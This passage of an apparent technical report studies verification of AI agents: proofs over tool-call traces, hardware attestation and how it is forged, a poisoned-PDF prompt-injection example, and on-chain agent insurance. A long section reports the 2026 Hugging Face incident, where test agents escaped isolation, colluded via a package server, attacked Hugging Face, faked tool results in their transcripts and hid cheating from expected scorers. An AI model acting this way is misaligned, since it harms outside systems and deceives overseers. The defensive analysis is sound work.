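One set of constraints in the proof recomputes the hashes, and another evaluates the predicate, for instance by finding the recipient in each record of a sent email and checking that it is on the permitted list. The list can stay private too if the provider published a commitment to it before the session.

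This takes much less computing than proving the model's computation, because hashing a record and searching a list require far less arithmetic than producing the text. Solberg built constraints for the hash function BLAKE3 and measured 2.8 microseconds for each step, which processes 64 bytes. In a session with 500 records of 2,048 bytes each, hashing a record would take 33 steps and adding it to the chain would take one more, so the whole trace would need 17,000 steps, or about 48 milliseconds.

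A trace of that size might contain 250,000 tokens. At the rate Sable achieved for 4,096 tokens, proving the model's computation for the whole trace would take about an hour and a half, roughly 100,000 times as long as the 48 milliseconds. The 48-millisecond figure excludes the commitments, the predicate and the extra work of hiding the trace, which Sable doesn't do. But even if these made the proof a hundred times slower, it would take about five seconds.

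A proof could also cover many sessions. For example, the provider could run the betting test for drift over 10,000 sessions and prove that the score stayed below 100, without revealing which sessions contained violations. Hashing the traces would take about eight minutes at Solberg's rate.

A provider has no reason to prove that its own agent broke a rule, so the contract must say what happens when no proof arrives. It could count a proof that is still missing after a deadline as a violation, as Hua and colleagues do with missing traces. The proof applies only to the trace behind the published hash. If the harness never recorded a forbidden email, the provider can still prove that every recorded email was allowed.

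### How a poisoned document passes

Recomputation and proofs of inference check only whether an output follows from a given model and input, so an output can pass even when it breaks the agent's rules. Suppose an email assistant may write only to Alice, and an attacker adds a line to a supplier's PDF instructing it to send the payroll file to the attacker. The harness passes the PDF to the model, and the model writes a tool call that sends the file.

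A verifier who repeats the computation uses the recorded input, including the attacker's line. The activations match the fingerprints and the tokens match those generated with the same seed, so the reply passes both TOPLOC and Token-DiFR. It would also pass a Sable check, because the statement in the proof includes the full prompt, and the promised model did give this output. TOPLOC detected the hidden instruction about tacos only because the verifier's copy of the prompt didn't contain it.

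A predicate on the trace catches this attack, but it misses others. The table compares the two kinds of check on four possible incidents.

| Incident | Check on the model | Predicate on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned PDF makes the assistant email the attacker | Passes | Violated |
| The provider uses a cheaper model, which emails only Alice | Fails | Satisfied |
| The poisoned PDF makes the assistant send Alice a file she should not see | Passes | Satisfied |
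| The assistant emails the attacker, and the harness deletes that call from the record | Passes for the remaining calls | Satisfied |

The provider can also invent the input. It could write a fake customer email, run the promised model on it and produce a valid proof of the reply. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence from the source of each input, such as a signature from the mail gateway. Hidden instructions are easier to deal with. Solberg requires the client to receive the complete input, including the provider's system prompt, and to reject any proof about a different input.

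These checks would have detected some of the earlier cases of drift. If a contract had fixed the weights of GPT-4 in March 2023, a proof against those weights would have failed after the June update, assuming the update changed them. Claude Code's replies would have passed despite the changes of 2026, because the model was the promised one throughout, but a verifier who compared the recorded inputs over time could have seen the new system prompt.

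A failed check can justify a penalty for breaking the promise to run a particular model, even if no one was harmed. With TOPLOC or DiFR, the penalty should depend on repeated failures, because an honest provider will sometimes fail by chance. Ong and colleagues warn that customers could also cause failures by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors, so the auditor should select the replies to test from traffic that the claimant doesn't control.

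With exact proofs, a missing proof is again the difficult case. The provider may be hiding a substitution, but Solberg notes that an honest prover also has to stop if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, which happens on some inputs. If the weights are public, anyone can rerun the integer model to check whether this happened. For a closed model, the contract must either give an auditor access to the weights or hold the provider responsible for unexplained failures.

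## Hardware attestation of what an agent runs

With hardware attestation, a provider runs its ordinary model, and the processor signs a statement of which software and weights it loaded. An exact proof of inference instead requires the provider to serve an integer version of the model and do many times more computing. With attestation, however, the verifier has to trust the company that made the processor and anyone who can physically reach the machine.

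The processor isolates the software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypts its memory, so the rest of the machine can't read or change it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this mode also encrypts the links between GPUs, so a large model can run across several of them.

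### Attestation step by step

Suppose a customer wants to check that the provider's email assistant uses the promised model.

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the firmware and the software it loads. This hash is the measurement. The GPU measures its own boot code, firmware and security mode.
2. The weights usually arrive later because they are too large to include in the start-up software. The measured software hashes them as it loads them, and it can hash the system prompt and the list of tools too.
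3. The customer sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the other hashes and the challenge with a secret key that should never leave the chip. Without the challenge, the provider could save one good statement and send it again after changing the model.
5. The customer checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's, which is public.
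6. The customer compares the hashes with the expected values.

The GPU needs a separate check. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a scheme for attesting properties of large models in which the virtual machine trusts the GPU only after obtaining a signed report from it.

The customer also has to know that the attested machine is the one answering. The virtual machine can create a new key pair and include the public key in the signed statement. The customer then encrypts requests with that key. However, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. With all seven, a customer could verify an honest server and still send data to a malicious one. The flaw affected the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

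A verifier also needs expected values to compare the measurements against. If the provider publishes the source code and build instructions, anyone can rebuild the software and compute its hash. If the weights are secret, a customer can only compare their current hash with an earlier one. This shows whether the weights have changed, but not whether they were the promised ones to begin with.

### A mismatch as a trigger

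A contract could list the accepted hashes for the assistant's firmware, software, weights, prompt and permitted recipients. An auditor would send challenges at random times, and the trigger would fire if a validly signed statement contained an unlisted hash. The check has no sampling error, since changing a single bit of the weights changes their hash.

Hardware attestation also fills a gap in configuration monitoring. Quadri's KYA can show that someone edited an agent's approved definition, but not that the running agent uses that definition. If the attested harness itself reads the definition and reports its hash, the auditor has evidence of both the edit and the definition in use.

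Most false alarms would come from legitimate updates, because even a security patch changes the measurement. A named reviewer could sign the new hash before the update takes effect, as with other configuration changes. The contract should remove old versions from the list of approved versions once somebody finds a serious flaw in them. If the provider sends no attestation by a deadline, that should count against it, as with missing proofs.

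An attestation describes only one machine, so an auditor who checks 20 of a provider's 1,000 servers at random each day will take 50 days on average to find a single altered one. It is better for the customer's software to require an attestation before every session. If the measurement had covered the context-window setting, such a check could have exposed Claude's routing error of August 2025 at the first misrouted request.

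A provider or customer can also stop an agent from starting if there is a mismatch. In October 2025, Fortanix (2025) announced an agent platform with Nvidia that combines attestation of several components with controlled release of encryption keys. When key release depends on attestation, a machine that fails the check can't decrypt the weights.

### Keeping the log key away from the agent

An agent with command-line access may be able to edit its own log and recompute the hash chain. To prevent this, the provider can run the recording software in a separate confidential virtual machine. At start-up, the recorder creates a signing key, and the processor's statement includes the matching public key. Every tool call has to pass through the recorder, which adds it to the chain and signs the new fingerprint. The agent can't read the signing key because the processor encrypts the recorder's memory.

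If someone later edits the third record, they can't produce a matching signature. In KYA, the operator who holds the key could.

The recorder must log the calls itself as they pass. If it signed whatever text the agent sent, the agent could get a genuine signature on a false record. If someone deleted the last ten records, checking the signatures wouldn't detect it, because the shorter chain would still be valid. Hua and colleagues' signed checkpoints, which the user receives after every step, would expose the deletion.

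An agent might also use a bug in the recorder to take it over while it is running. The measurement taken at start-up would still match, which is a good reason to keep the recorder small and give it few features.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses attestation to connect a deployed model with its safety tests. Developers often won't hand over a model's weights, and auditors won't hand over their test questions because the developer could use them to cheat. Each side therefore encrypts its material with a key created inside a TEE. The audit code runs against the model there, and only an overall score comes out. The processor signs a statement that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions, and the TEE publishes this statement in a public log.

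When a customer later uses the model, another TEE fetches the statement from the log and hashes the weights that the provider has loaded. If the hash differs from the audited one, the TEE stops before the model can answer, which makes this check a drift trigger with an automatic consequence. Otherwise, each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. A customer who receives a bad reply can show it to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

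The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, without a GPU. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic content, and repeated the tests on ordinary machines.

| | Enclave, 4-bit | Same number of cores, no enclave, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
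| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. The paper's introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside the enclave. At the paper's prices, inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. A 500-token reply from the enclave takes four and a half minutes.

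Newer hardware removes much of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues thought that a version using GPUs with TEE support might reduce it to five times. *πCreds* (2026), which proposes credentials issued by models inside TEEs, reports from earlier measurements that many language-model workloads slow down only minimally, because most of the overhead comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU.

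The audited model may differ from the one customers use. When a model is too big for the TEE, the system lets the developer audit a 4-bit version and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the 4-bit version was derived from the full model. In the prototype's results, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on the exam than the 16-bit one, although the GPU test also used a different context size. The audit score is therefore only an estimate for the full model, even though the statement correctly identifies the 4-bit model's source.

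### A draft chain from training data to output

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, sketches a longer chain of signed records, each containing the hash of the previous one.

- The first record covers the training data. It arranges the hashes of all documents in a tree, so the developer can later prove that one document was in the collection without showing the rest.
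- The next contains a hash of the weights.
- If the developer compresses the model, another record gives the hashes before and after, and the rounding error in each layer.
- A deployment record names the loaded weights and the public key that will verify replies, and includes a hardware attestation.
- Finally, the provider signs each reply together with a hash of the request, the time and a serial number.

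The rounding errors are there because of a known attack. Sharif cites research in which a model looked harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously once compressed. The attack had a success rate of 88.7%. A developer might try the reverse if an audit tests only the compressed version.

The signatures show who made each claim, but not whether it is true. In the draft's example, the developer declares that all the training documents were licensed. Nothing proves that training on those documents produced the weights, because the weights record only refers to the data record. The draft's procedure for verifying the full chain also doesn't check the hardware attestation. Without that check, a provider that controls the signing key could use it to sign replies from any model.

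The draft recommends removing an old reply-signing key from the public list 30 days after its replacement. An insurer who examined a reply six months later for a late claim might need the provider's archive to verify it, so customers should save the keys themselves.

The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is labelled a work in progress and has no standing as a standard. Such drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one expired on 2 October 2026. A narrower individual draft by Tsyrulnikov, valid until 6 January 2027, defines signed receipts for single replies from Amazon's and Intel's TEEs but leaves out GPU attestation. Another draft, hosted by the IETF (2026), proposes a common format for claims about an agent's model parameters, training data and limits on data access.

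### Forged attestations

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server defeat the TEEs on current Intel and AMD processors. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A forger could instead have used the measurements a customer expected. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's attestation.

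In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a way for a malicious cloud company to forge AMD attestations without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD issued firmware updates. That September, SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported that another group had forged attestations on Intel's TDX. The attacker needed control of the server's software and brief physical access, and a simple software patch can't fix the flaw.

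The manufacturers mostly reply that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD planned no fix for the same reason. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access, even though AMD also considers that flaw out of scope.

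*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains this as a trade-off in which manufacturers accepted weaker physical protection in exchange for very low overhead. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines. That may suit a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but it is much less suitable for a drift trigger, because the party suspected of cheating may own the server.

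Suppose a provider runs an agent on its own machines and must pay if the model changes. If the attestation matches, the provider either kept the model unchanged or forged the attestation. A mismatch is good evidence that the model changed, because the provider is unlikely to forge an attestation that costs it money. But if the provider collects the payout, it can trigger one without forgery by deliberately loading an unlisted model.

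*Attestable Audits* included physical attackers among its adversaries and relied on memory encryption to stop them. The TEE.fail attack, published a few months later, made that assumption unsafe on the Intel and AMD hardware that Schnabl and colleagues suggest as alternatives to Amazon's. They also propose running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips, so a cheat would have to forge several kinds of attestation. But someone who broke any one of the TEEs could steal the weights and the questions.

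Hosting the agent with an independent cloud company is a more practical defence, since the AI provider would then need help from inside the data centre. Secret Labs, which sells TEE-based computing, claims that TEE.fail is effectively impossible in a guarded data centre. It has joined Proof of Cloud, a consortium of TEE companies that check that each other's servers are in such data centres. These checks depend on members being honest about one another, and they do little when the cloud company is also the AI provider.

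The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successfully forged attestation looks valid to the customer.

### Signals from outside the server

An auditor who doesn't trust the server can measure it from outside. The mail gateway's log provides such a measurement for the email assistant, as Dai and colleagues' external ledger did for the agents they tested.

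Network traffic can also reveal a change of model. The weights of Llama 4 take up about 400 GB, while a 500-token reply is about 2 kB of text. Loading new weights over the network would move as much data as 200 million replies, and a meter on the cable would show it even if the traffic were encrypted. The auditor could also limit the incoming connection to one megabit per second, which is enough for many text requests but would make the transfer take 37 days. These methods would miss a second model that was already on the server's disks or was carried in by hand. They would also miss a new system prompt, which is only a few kilobytes and would look like any other request.

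Power draw gives weaker evidence. Suppose a server uses 5 kilowatts while producing 2,000 tokens per second, or 2.5 joules per token, and a cheaper model needs a quarter as much. If the provider sends 20% of requests to the cheaper model, average energy use falls by 15%, to about 2.1 joules per token. Longer prompts or fuller batches could easily change the figure by that much. A very low reading could show that the server didn't do enough computing to run the promised model, but a normal reading would prove little, because the provider can use up power on pointless calculations. Power draw also wouldn't reveal a switch to a model of the same size with different weights.

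A separate monitoring device could provide a more complete record. The auditor would seal it onto the server's only network cable, where it would hash everything that enters or leaves and sign the hashes with its own key. In a dispute, the provider would have to hand over data that matched the hashes, and the auditor could recompute a random sample of the replies. This check wouldn't depend on the server's TEE. But the provider could bypass the device with a second cable or tamper with it, so the auditor would need to inspect the site.

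Mail gateways and power meters are ordinary equipment, but the transfer limit, the energy test and the sealed recorder are proposals for detecting drift, and the power figures are assumptions. Before any payment depends on these three mechanisms, a trial on the provider's own hardware would have to measure how often legitimate traffic sets them off.

### Unchanged code, changed behaviour

Even a genuine attestation identifies only the code and weights, which can stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes. During Claude's compiler bug of August 2025, for example, the software's hash would have been the same whether an answer was right or wrong. An attested email assistant can also follow malicious instructions in a PDF, or send mail to the wrong person because the company directory has changed. Sharif's draft explicitly excludes methods of verifying behaviour.

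A matching attestation helps to find the cause of drift. If an assistant's violation rate triples while all the hashes stay the same, and nobody has forged them, the investigator can turn to the assistant's inputs and memory, server load and users' requests.

Attestation is more useful for a program simple enough that someone can predict its behaviour by reading its code. Suppose the attested software includes a filter that blocks every message to an unlisted address, and all the assistant's mail must pass through it. A customer can read the filter's code to confirm that it blocks these messages. It will continue to do so however much the model's behaviour drifts, as long as the hardware runs the attested code.

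## Agents that altered their own records in the Hugging Face incident

A signed log can still contain false entries, because the signature shows only that nobody has edited the log since it was signed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing learned to put false entries into their own records. They had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, the same day that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside view, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI supplied their data and could remove non-public information from their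 text.

### How the two companies found out

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. About 1,200 of them left messages for each other on a shared server that supplied their software packages. Roughly 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

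At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the agents obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, which the company had detected largely with its own AI.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm about unusual requests inside its research systems, but these requests weren't part of the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline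 of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation.

OpenAI took nine days to connect the first leak with its agents, and told the public on 21 July, ten days after the leak (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack within three days and disclosed it after five. The companies made the connection by matching credentials and addresses, and didn't have to interpret anything the agents had written.

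### The altered transcripts

Hua and colleagues correctly cite the investigation as finding altered tool results in about 7% of reviewed transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%. Most of those transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, and the others from a search for signs of the intrusion, so the figure is not the rate among all the agents OpenAI launched. It is also not the share of tool results that were false, since one false entry is enough to count a transcript that may run to millions of tokens.

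Altered entries in the transcript showed commands that had not run or results that the commands had not produced. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that returned "SPOOFTEST" when it should have returned "REAL". There may be more cases, because the language model used for classification missed some that the investigators knew about, and more skilful alterations would be harder to find. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering, and looser definitions put the figure at about 50%.

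Many agents also aimed to erase earlier entries. Some edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a different mechanism. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletions up to 13 July, the end of the period they studied. They could not rule out later ones, because the agents took control of more of OpenAI's systems over the next six days.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors use a different record. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published, so they don't discuss the discrepancy. An insurer would need to know which record its trigger uses.

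The agents' written reasoning shows why they altered their records. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and had found improper ways to produce the expected answers. After reading the benchmark's published paper, they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not running that check, so the improper answers would have passed anyway, and the agents tampered only because they expected their records to be read. A trigger that reads an agent's trace could give it the same motive, if the agent knows about the trigger and has learned in training to seek a good verdict.

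### Evidence from outside the agent's reach

The agents could not reach the transcripts, so editing local files did not alter them. The transcripts still recorded false results, because the agents interfered with the tools before the results reached the log. Hash chains, signing keys held in hardware, and Hua and colleagues' signed checkpoints would all have preserved these false entries. Hua and colleagues cite the incident as a reason not to trust an agent's own account. However, they assume that the agent can't modify the harness or bypass the recording, and they leave attacks on the recording to future work.

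A second copy also protects against accidents. The agents' test environments sometimes reset, which wiped recent entries. The investigators estimate that this lost 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Those entries would have survived if another party had received each one as soon as the harness wrote it.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. One untraced message in 100 is consistent with up to about 5% of the board's messages coming from agents outside the dataset.

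An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much less complete. The same kind of comparison showed that it contained only about 30% of the agents' activity. The investigators could not have measured how much was missing by examining those transcripts alone.

An insurance contract could require the same check. The verifier would pick random events from an outside record, such as a mail gateway's log, and the provider would have to produce the matching entry for each from its traces. If 10% of events were missing from those traces, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one missing event. If 2% were missing, the verifier would need to sample about 150 events for a 95% chance.

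When an agent attacks someone else's system, that system's logs can serve as an outside record of what the agent did. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside server that the agents had used. It then correlated those actions with its own platform's logs. But the agents had also gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, and that much access may let an intruder edit the logs kept there. To guard against this, a company should send its logs to a separate store as it writes them.

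OpenAI's transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated the rest from moments when an agent happened to see the time. This was good enough for a history of the attack, but a policy that covers a fixed period would need an outside party to timestamp each entry when it is made.

Wijk and colleagues also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents overlooked much of the data for one graph and invented differences between two datasets. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected it. If money depends on the result, it is reasonable to use a model to find suspicious entries, but a fixed comparison with outside records should decide the claim.

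### Signals that needed no reading of intent

OpenAI's list of events includes several that a fixed rule could have caught before Hugging Face's data leaked on 11 July.

| Signal | First dated case | What OpenAI noticed or did | Time before the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents meant to be isolated | 12 May | An internal team saw some in late May | 59 days |
| Contact with an outside host through the package server | 26 May | The same team saw some forbidden internet access | 45 days |
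| Unauthorised administrator accounts | 26 June | Staff found one on 5 July, after an outage | 14 days |
| A scan of the internal network | 27 June | An alarm went off, and the test continued | About 14 days |
| Contact with an outside host after OpenAI rebuilt the server | 8 July | No alarm reported | 3 days |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of them could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June, for instance, its responders traced an alarm to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The signal was clear enough to act on, but nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to it.

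Stopping the run might only have delayed the attack. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, fixed the flaw the agents had used, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents were on the public internet again. A trigger's consequence should therefore include a condition for restarting, such as having an outsider try to escape the rebuilt environment.

OpenAI allowed certain agents to read the web, and on 26 May some of them used that access to create files on Hugging Face with other people's credentials. A list of permitted hosts that included Hugging Face would have allowed this, so the rule should also specify whether an agent may upload anything. A rule against messages has to distinguish them from normal use of the package server. The investigators' first impression was that fewer than 5% of the other entries in the part of the server that held the main board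 came from normal use, so false alarms there might have been rare.

Other signals depended on knowing the agent's intent. A download looks much the same whether an agent is solving its task or cheating, and the difference often appeared only in its written reasoning. OpenAI now uses a monitor that reads this reasoning together with the agent's actions, and estimates that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and gives no false alarm rate, so it's weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a new kind of attack. Relying on agents to report each other would not have worked. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent did so.

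OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, and it is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds. This is much closer to a trigger, though OpenAI still keeps the records and decides whether an alarm is false.

### When an agent recognises a test

The agents in the incident could tell they were being tested, and they planned around the scorer they expected. Some warned newcomers not to look at the improper answers, so that the newcomers' transcripts would contain no evidence of it. An agent with the same knowledge could instead follow the rules in tests and break them in real work, and a trigger based only on test runs would not detect this.

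Suppose a provider promises a violation rate of at most 2%, but its agent violates the policy in 6% of real runs and never when it recognises a test. If the agent recognises a share r of the tests, an auditor using these tests will see a violation rate of 6% × (1 − r). As with a provider that sends some requests to a cheaper model, the auditor can allow for this by betting on a smaller rise. But once the agent recognises two-thirds of the tests, the observed rate is 2%, which is within the promise, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the breach.

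Tests can also mislead when the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler prompts used in research. This comparison doesn't show how often the model recognised a test, but it suggests that a rate measured in one setting may be a poor guide to the rate in another. If the rate is 10% in tests and 0.1% in customers' sessions, a careless edit to the production prompt could raise the rate in those sessions to 1% without changing the test result, because the tests don't use that prompt.

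No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a test with only solvable tasks would probably have shown much less of this behaviour.

A trigger should therefore count violations in real sessions, using records from the systems that the agent acts on. Test runs are still useful for comparison. If the same kind of task produces violations in 1% of tests and 5% of real sessions, the auditor should find out whether the agent is recognising the tests. But a trigger limited to customers' sessions would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test and was carried out mostly by a model that OpenAI never intended to release. To protect outsiders, a trigger must also cover the provider's own tests.

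## Verifiable agent insurance, a smart contract that pays on proven violations

A customer who can prove that an agent broke a rule may still recover very little. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 limit each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. In their scheme, verifiable agent insurance, the provider sets money aside before anyone uses the agent, and a smart contract pays it out when a verifier confirms a violation. Each finding covers one session, so the scheme detects individual violations rather than drift, though a contract could count violations over time.

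The scheme relies on escrow, bonds and slashing. In escrow, a neutral holder, here the smart contract, keeps money and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. A bond is a deposit that someone forfeits if they lose a dispute or break a rule, and slashing means taking some or all of a deposit as a penalty. *Quantifying Trust* proposed a similar arrangement for agent transactions in 2026, in which the service fee is held in escrow, the provider can lose collateral after a covered failure, and claims are paid up to a limit. Automatic penalties predate AI agents. In *IKP*, Matsumoto and Reischuk describe a platform that responds automatically to unauthorised website certificates and rewards people who report them.

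### One claim from start to finish

Suppose the provider promises that its email assistant will write only to alice@example.com.

1. The provider picks a predicate that checks recipients. It sets the parameters, which are the email tool, the field that holds the recipient, and the permitted list. It registers hashes of the predicate and parameters on Base, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. It also fixes a payout of 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) and deposits a reserve of 1 ether. The fees in the paper imply a price of roughly $2,700 per ether, so the payout is worth about $270 and the reserve covers ten claims.
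2. When a session opens, the recording software creates a signing key. The provider registers the session, the customer's payout address and the matching public key on the ledger.
3. Before the assistant sends an email, the recording software signs a fingerprint of the planned call and sends it to the customer's program. The call runs only after that program has verified and stored the fingerprint. Otherwise the provider could send the email and never sign a record of it.
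4. After the call, the software adds the result to the trace and sends the customer a signed checkpoint of all the records so far. By default it also writes a hash to the ledger after ten new records or 30 seconds, and a final one when the session closes. The trace itself stays with the provider because it may contain private mail.
5. The customer finds out that the assistant wrote to a stranger. She files a claim with her newest checkpoint and posts a bond, and the contract sets aside 0.1 ether from the reserve.
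6. The provider has three days to send the trace and the list to the verifier. The verifier recomputes the hashes, compares them with the ledger and the customer's checkpoint, and runs the predicate.
7. If the predicate returns "violated", the contract pays the customer 0.1 ether and returns her bond. If it returns "satisfied", the 0.1 ether goes back into the reserve and the provider receives the bond.

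The customer also wins if the trace is missing or any hash doesn't match. They win if the predicate crashes too, so a provider can't avoid paying claims by registering a rule that doesn't run.

A customer who keeps no checkpoints has to rely on the hashes on the ledger. With the default settings, a record waits about 12 seconds on average before a ledger hash covers it, and the provider could alter it in that time.

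The customer has 30 days after the session's final hash to file a claim, or less if the provider retired the promise earlier. She can collect only once per promise and session, even if the assistant wrote to several strangers. The contract funds claims in the order they arrive, so an eleventh valid claim would have to wait for a new deposit, which may never come. The provider chooses the size of the reserve, and Hua and colleagues offer no method for setting it.

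Sixteen test claims were filed on Base. Six concerned permitted file writes and failed, as they should have. Eight concerned violations or altered evidence and succeeded. The other two concerned the deleted file write that only a signed checkpoint exposed. Each payout was worth less than a hundredth of a cent, so the tests show that the software works but not how well it would withstand people who stood to gain money.

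### How many violations the predicates caught

Hua and colleagues also ran their predicates on recorded runs from three benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. In τ³-bench, agents handle airline and retail customers under a written policy. ClawsBench sets office tasks in simulated services. The researchers gave these tasks to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A violating run counts as detected if the predicates flag at least one violation in it.

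| Benchmark and model | Violating runs | Detected, original records | Detected, structured records | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | Not tested | 7 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | Not tested | 9 of 97 |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51, or 5 with structured records |
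| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7%, or 7.4% with structured records |

The totals depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 60% of the violating runs. Without it, the predicates would have detected 18% of violating runs with the original records and 59% with the structured ones. A company whose agent does customer service should expect results closer to these figures.

AgentDojo's attacks are also unusually easy to catch. A payment to an attacker usually appears as a tool call with an unlisted recipient. Hua and colleagues used their knowledge of the attacks to write some of the promises, including one that forbids messages containing the benchmark's own phishing link, which a real provider would rarely know in advance.

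The gain on τ³-bench came mostly from recording the customer's permission as data. The researchers gave the agent a tool for asking the customer to approve an exact action, and promises that used these approvals caught violations in 136 runs. In 81 of the runs that the predicates still missed, a verifier would have had to determine whether the agent got something it told the customer from the customer or a tool, or made it up. No simple program can determine that from the trace.

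The labels are weakest on ClawsBench. AgentDojo checks whether an attack reached its goal, but for τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three language models labelled each run and the majority decided. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each benchmark and settled their disagreements. The models' labels matched theirs on 27 runs from τ³-bench and 24 from ClawsBench. In the ClawsBench sample, the people found five violations, and the models found only one of these. The counts imply that the models also marked two clean runs as violations. The 37.5% detection rate on ClawsBench is almost meaningless because it is based on only eight labelled violations, many of them doubtful.

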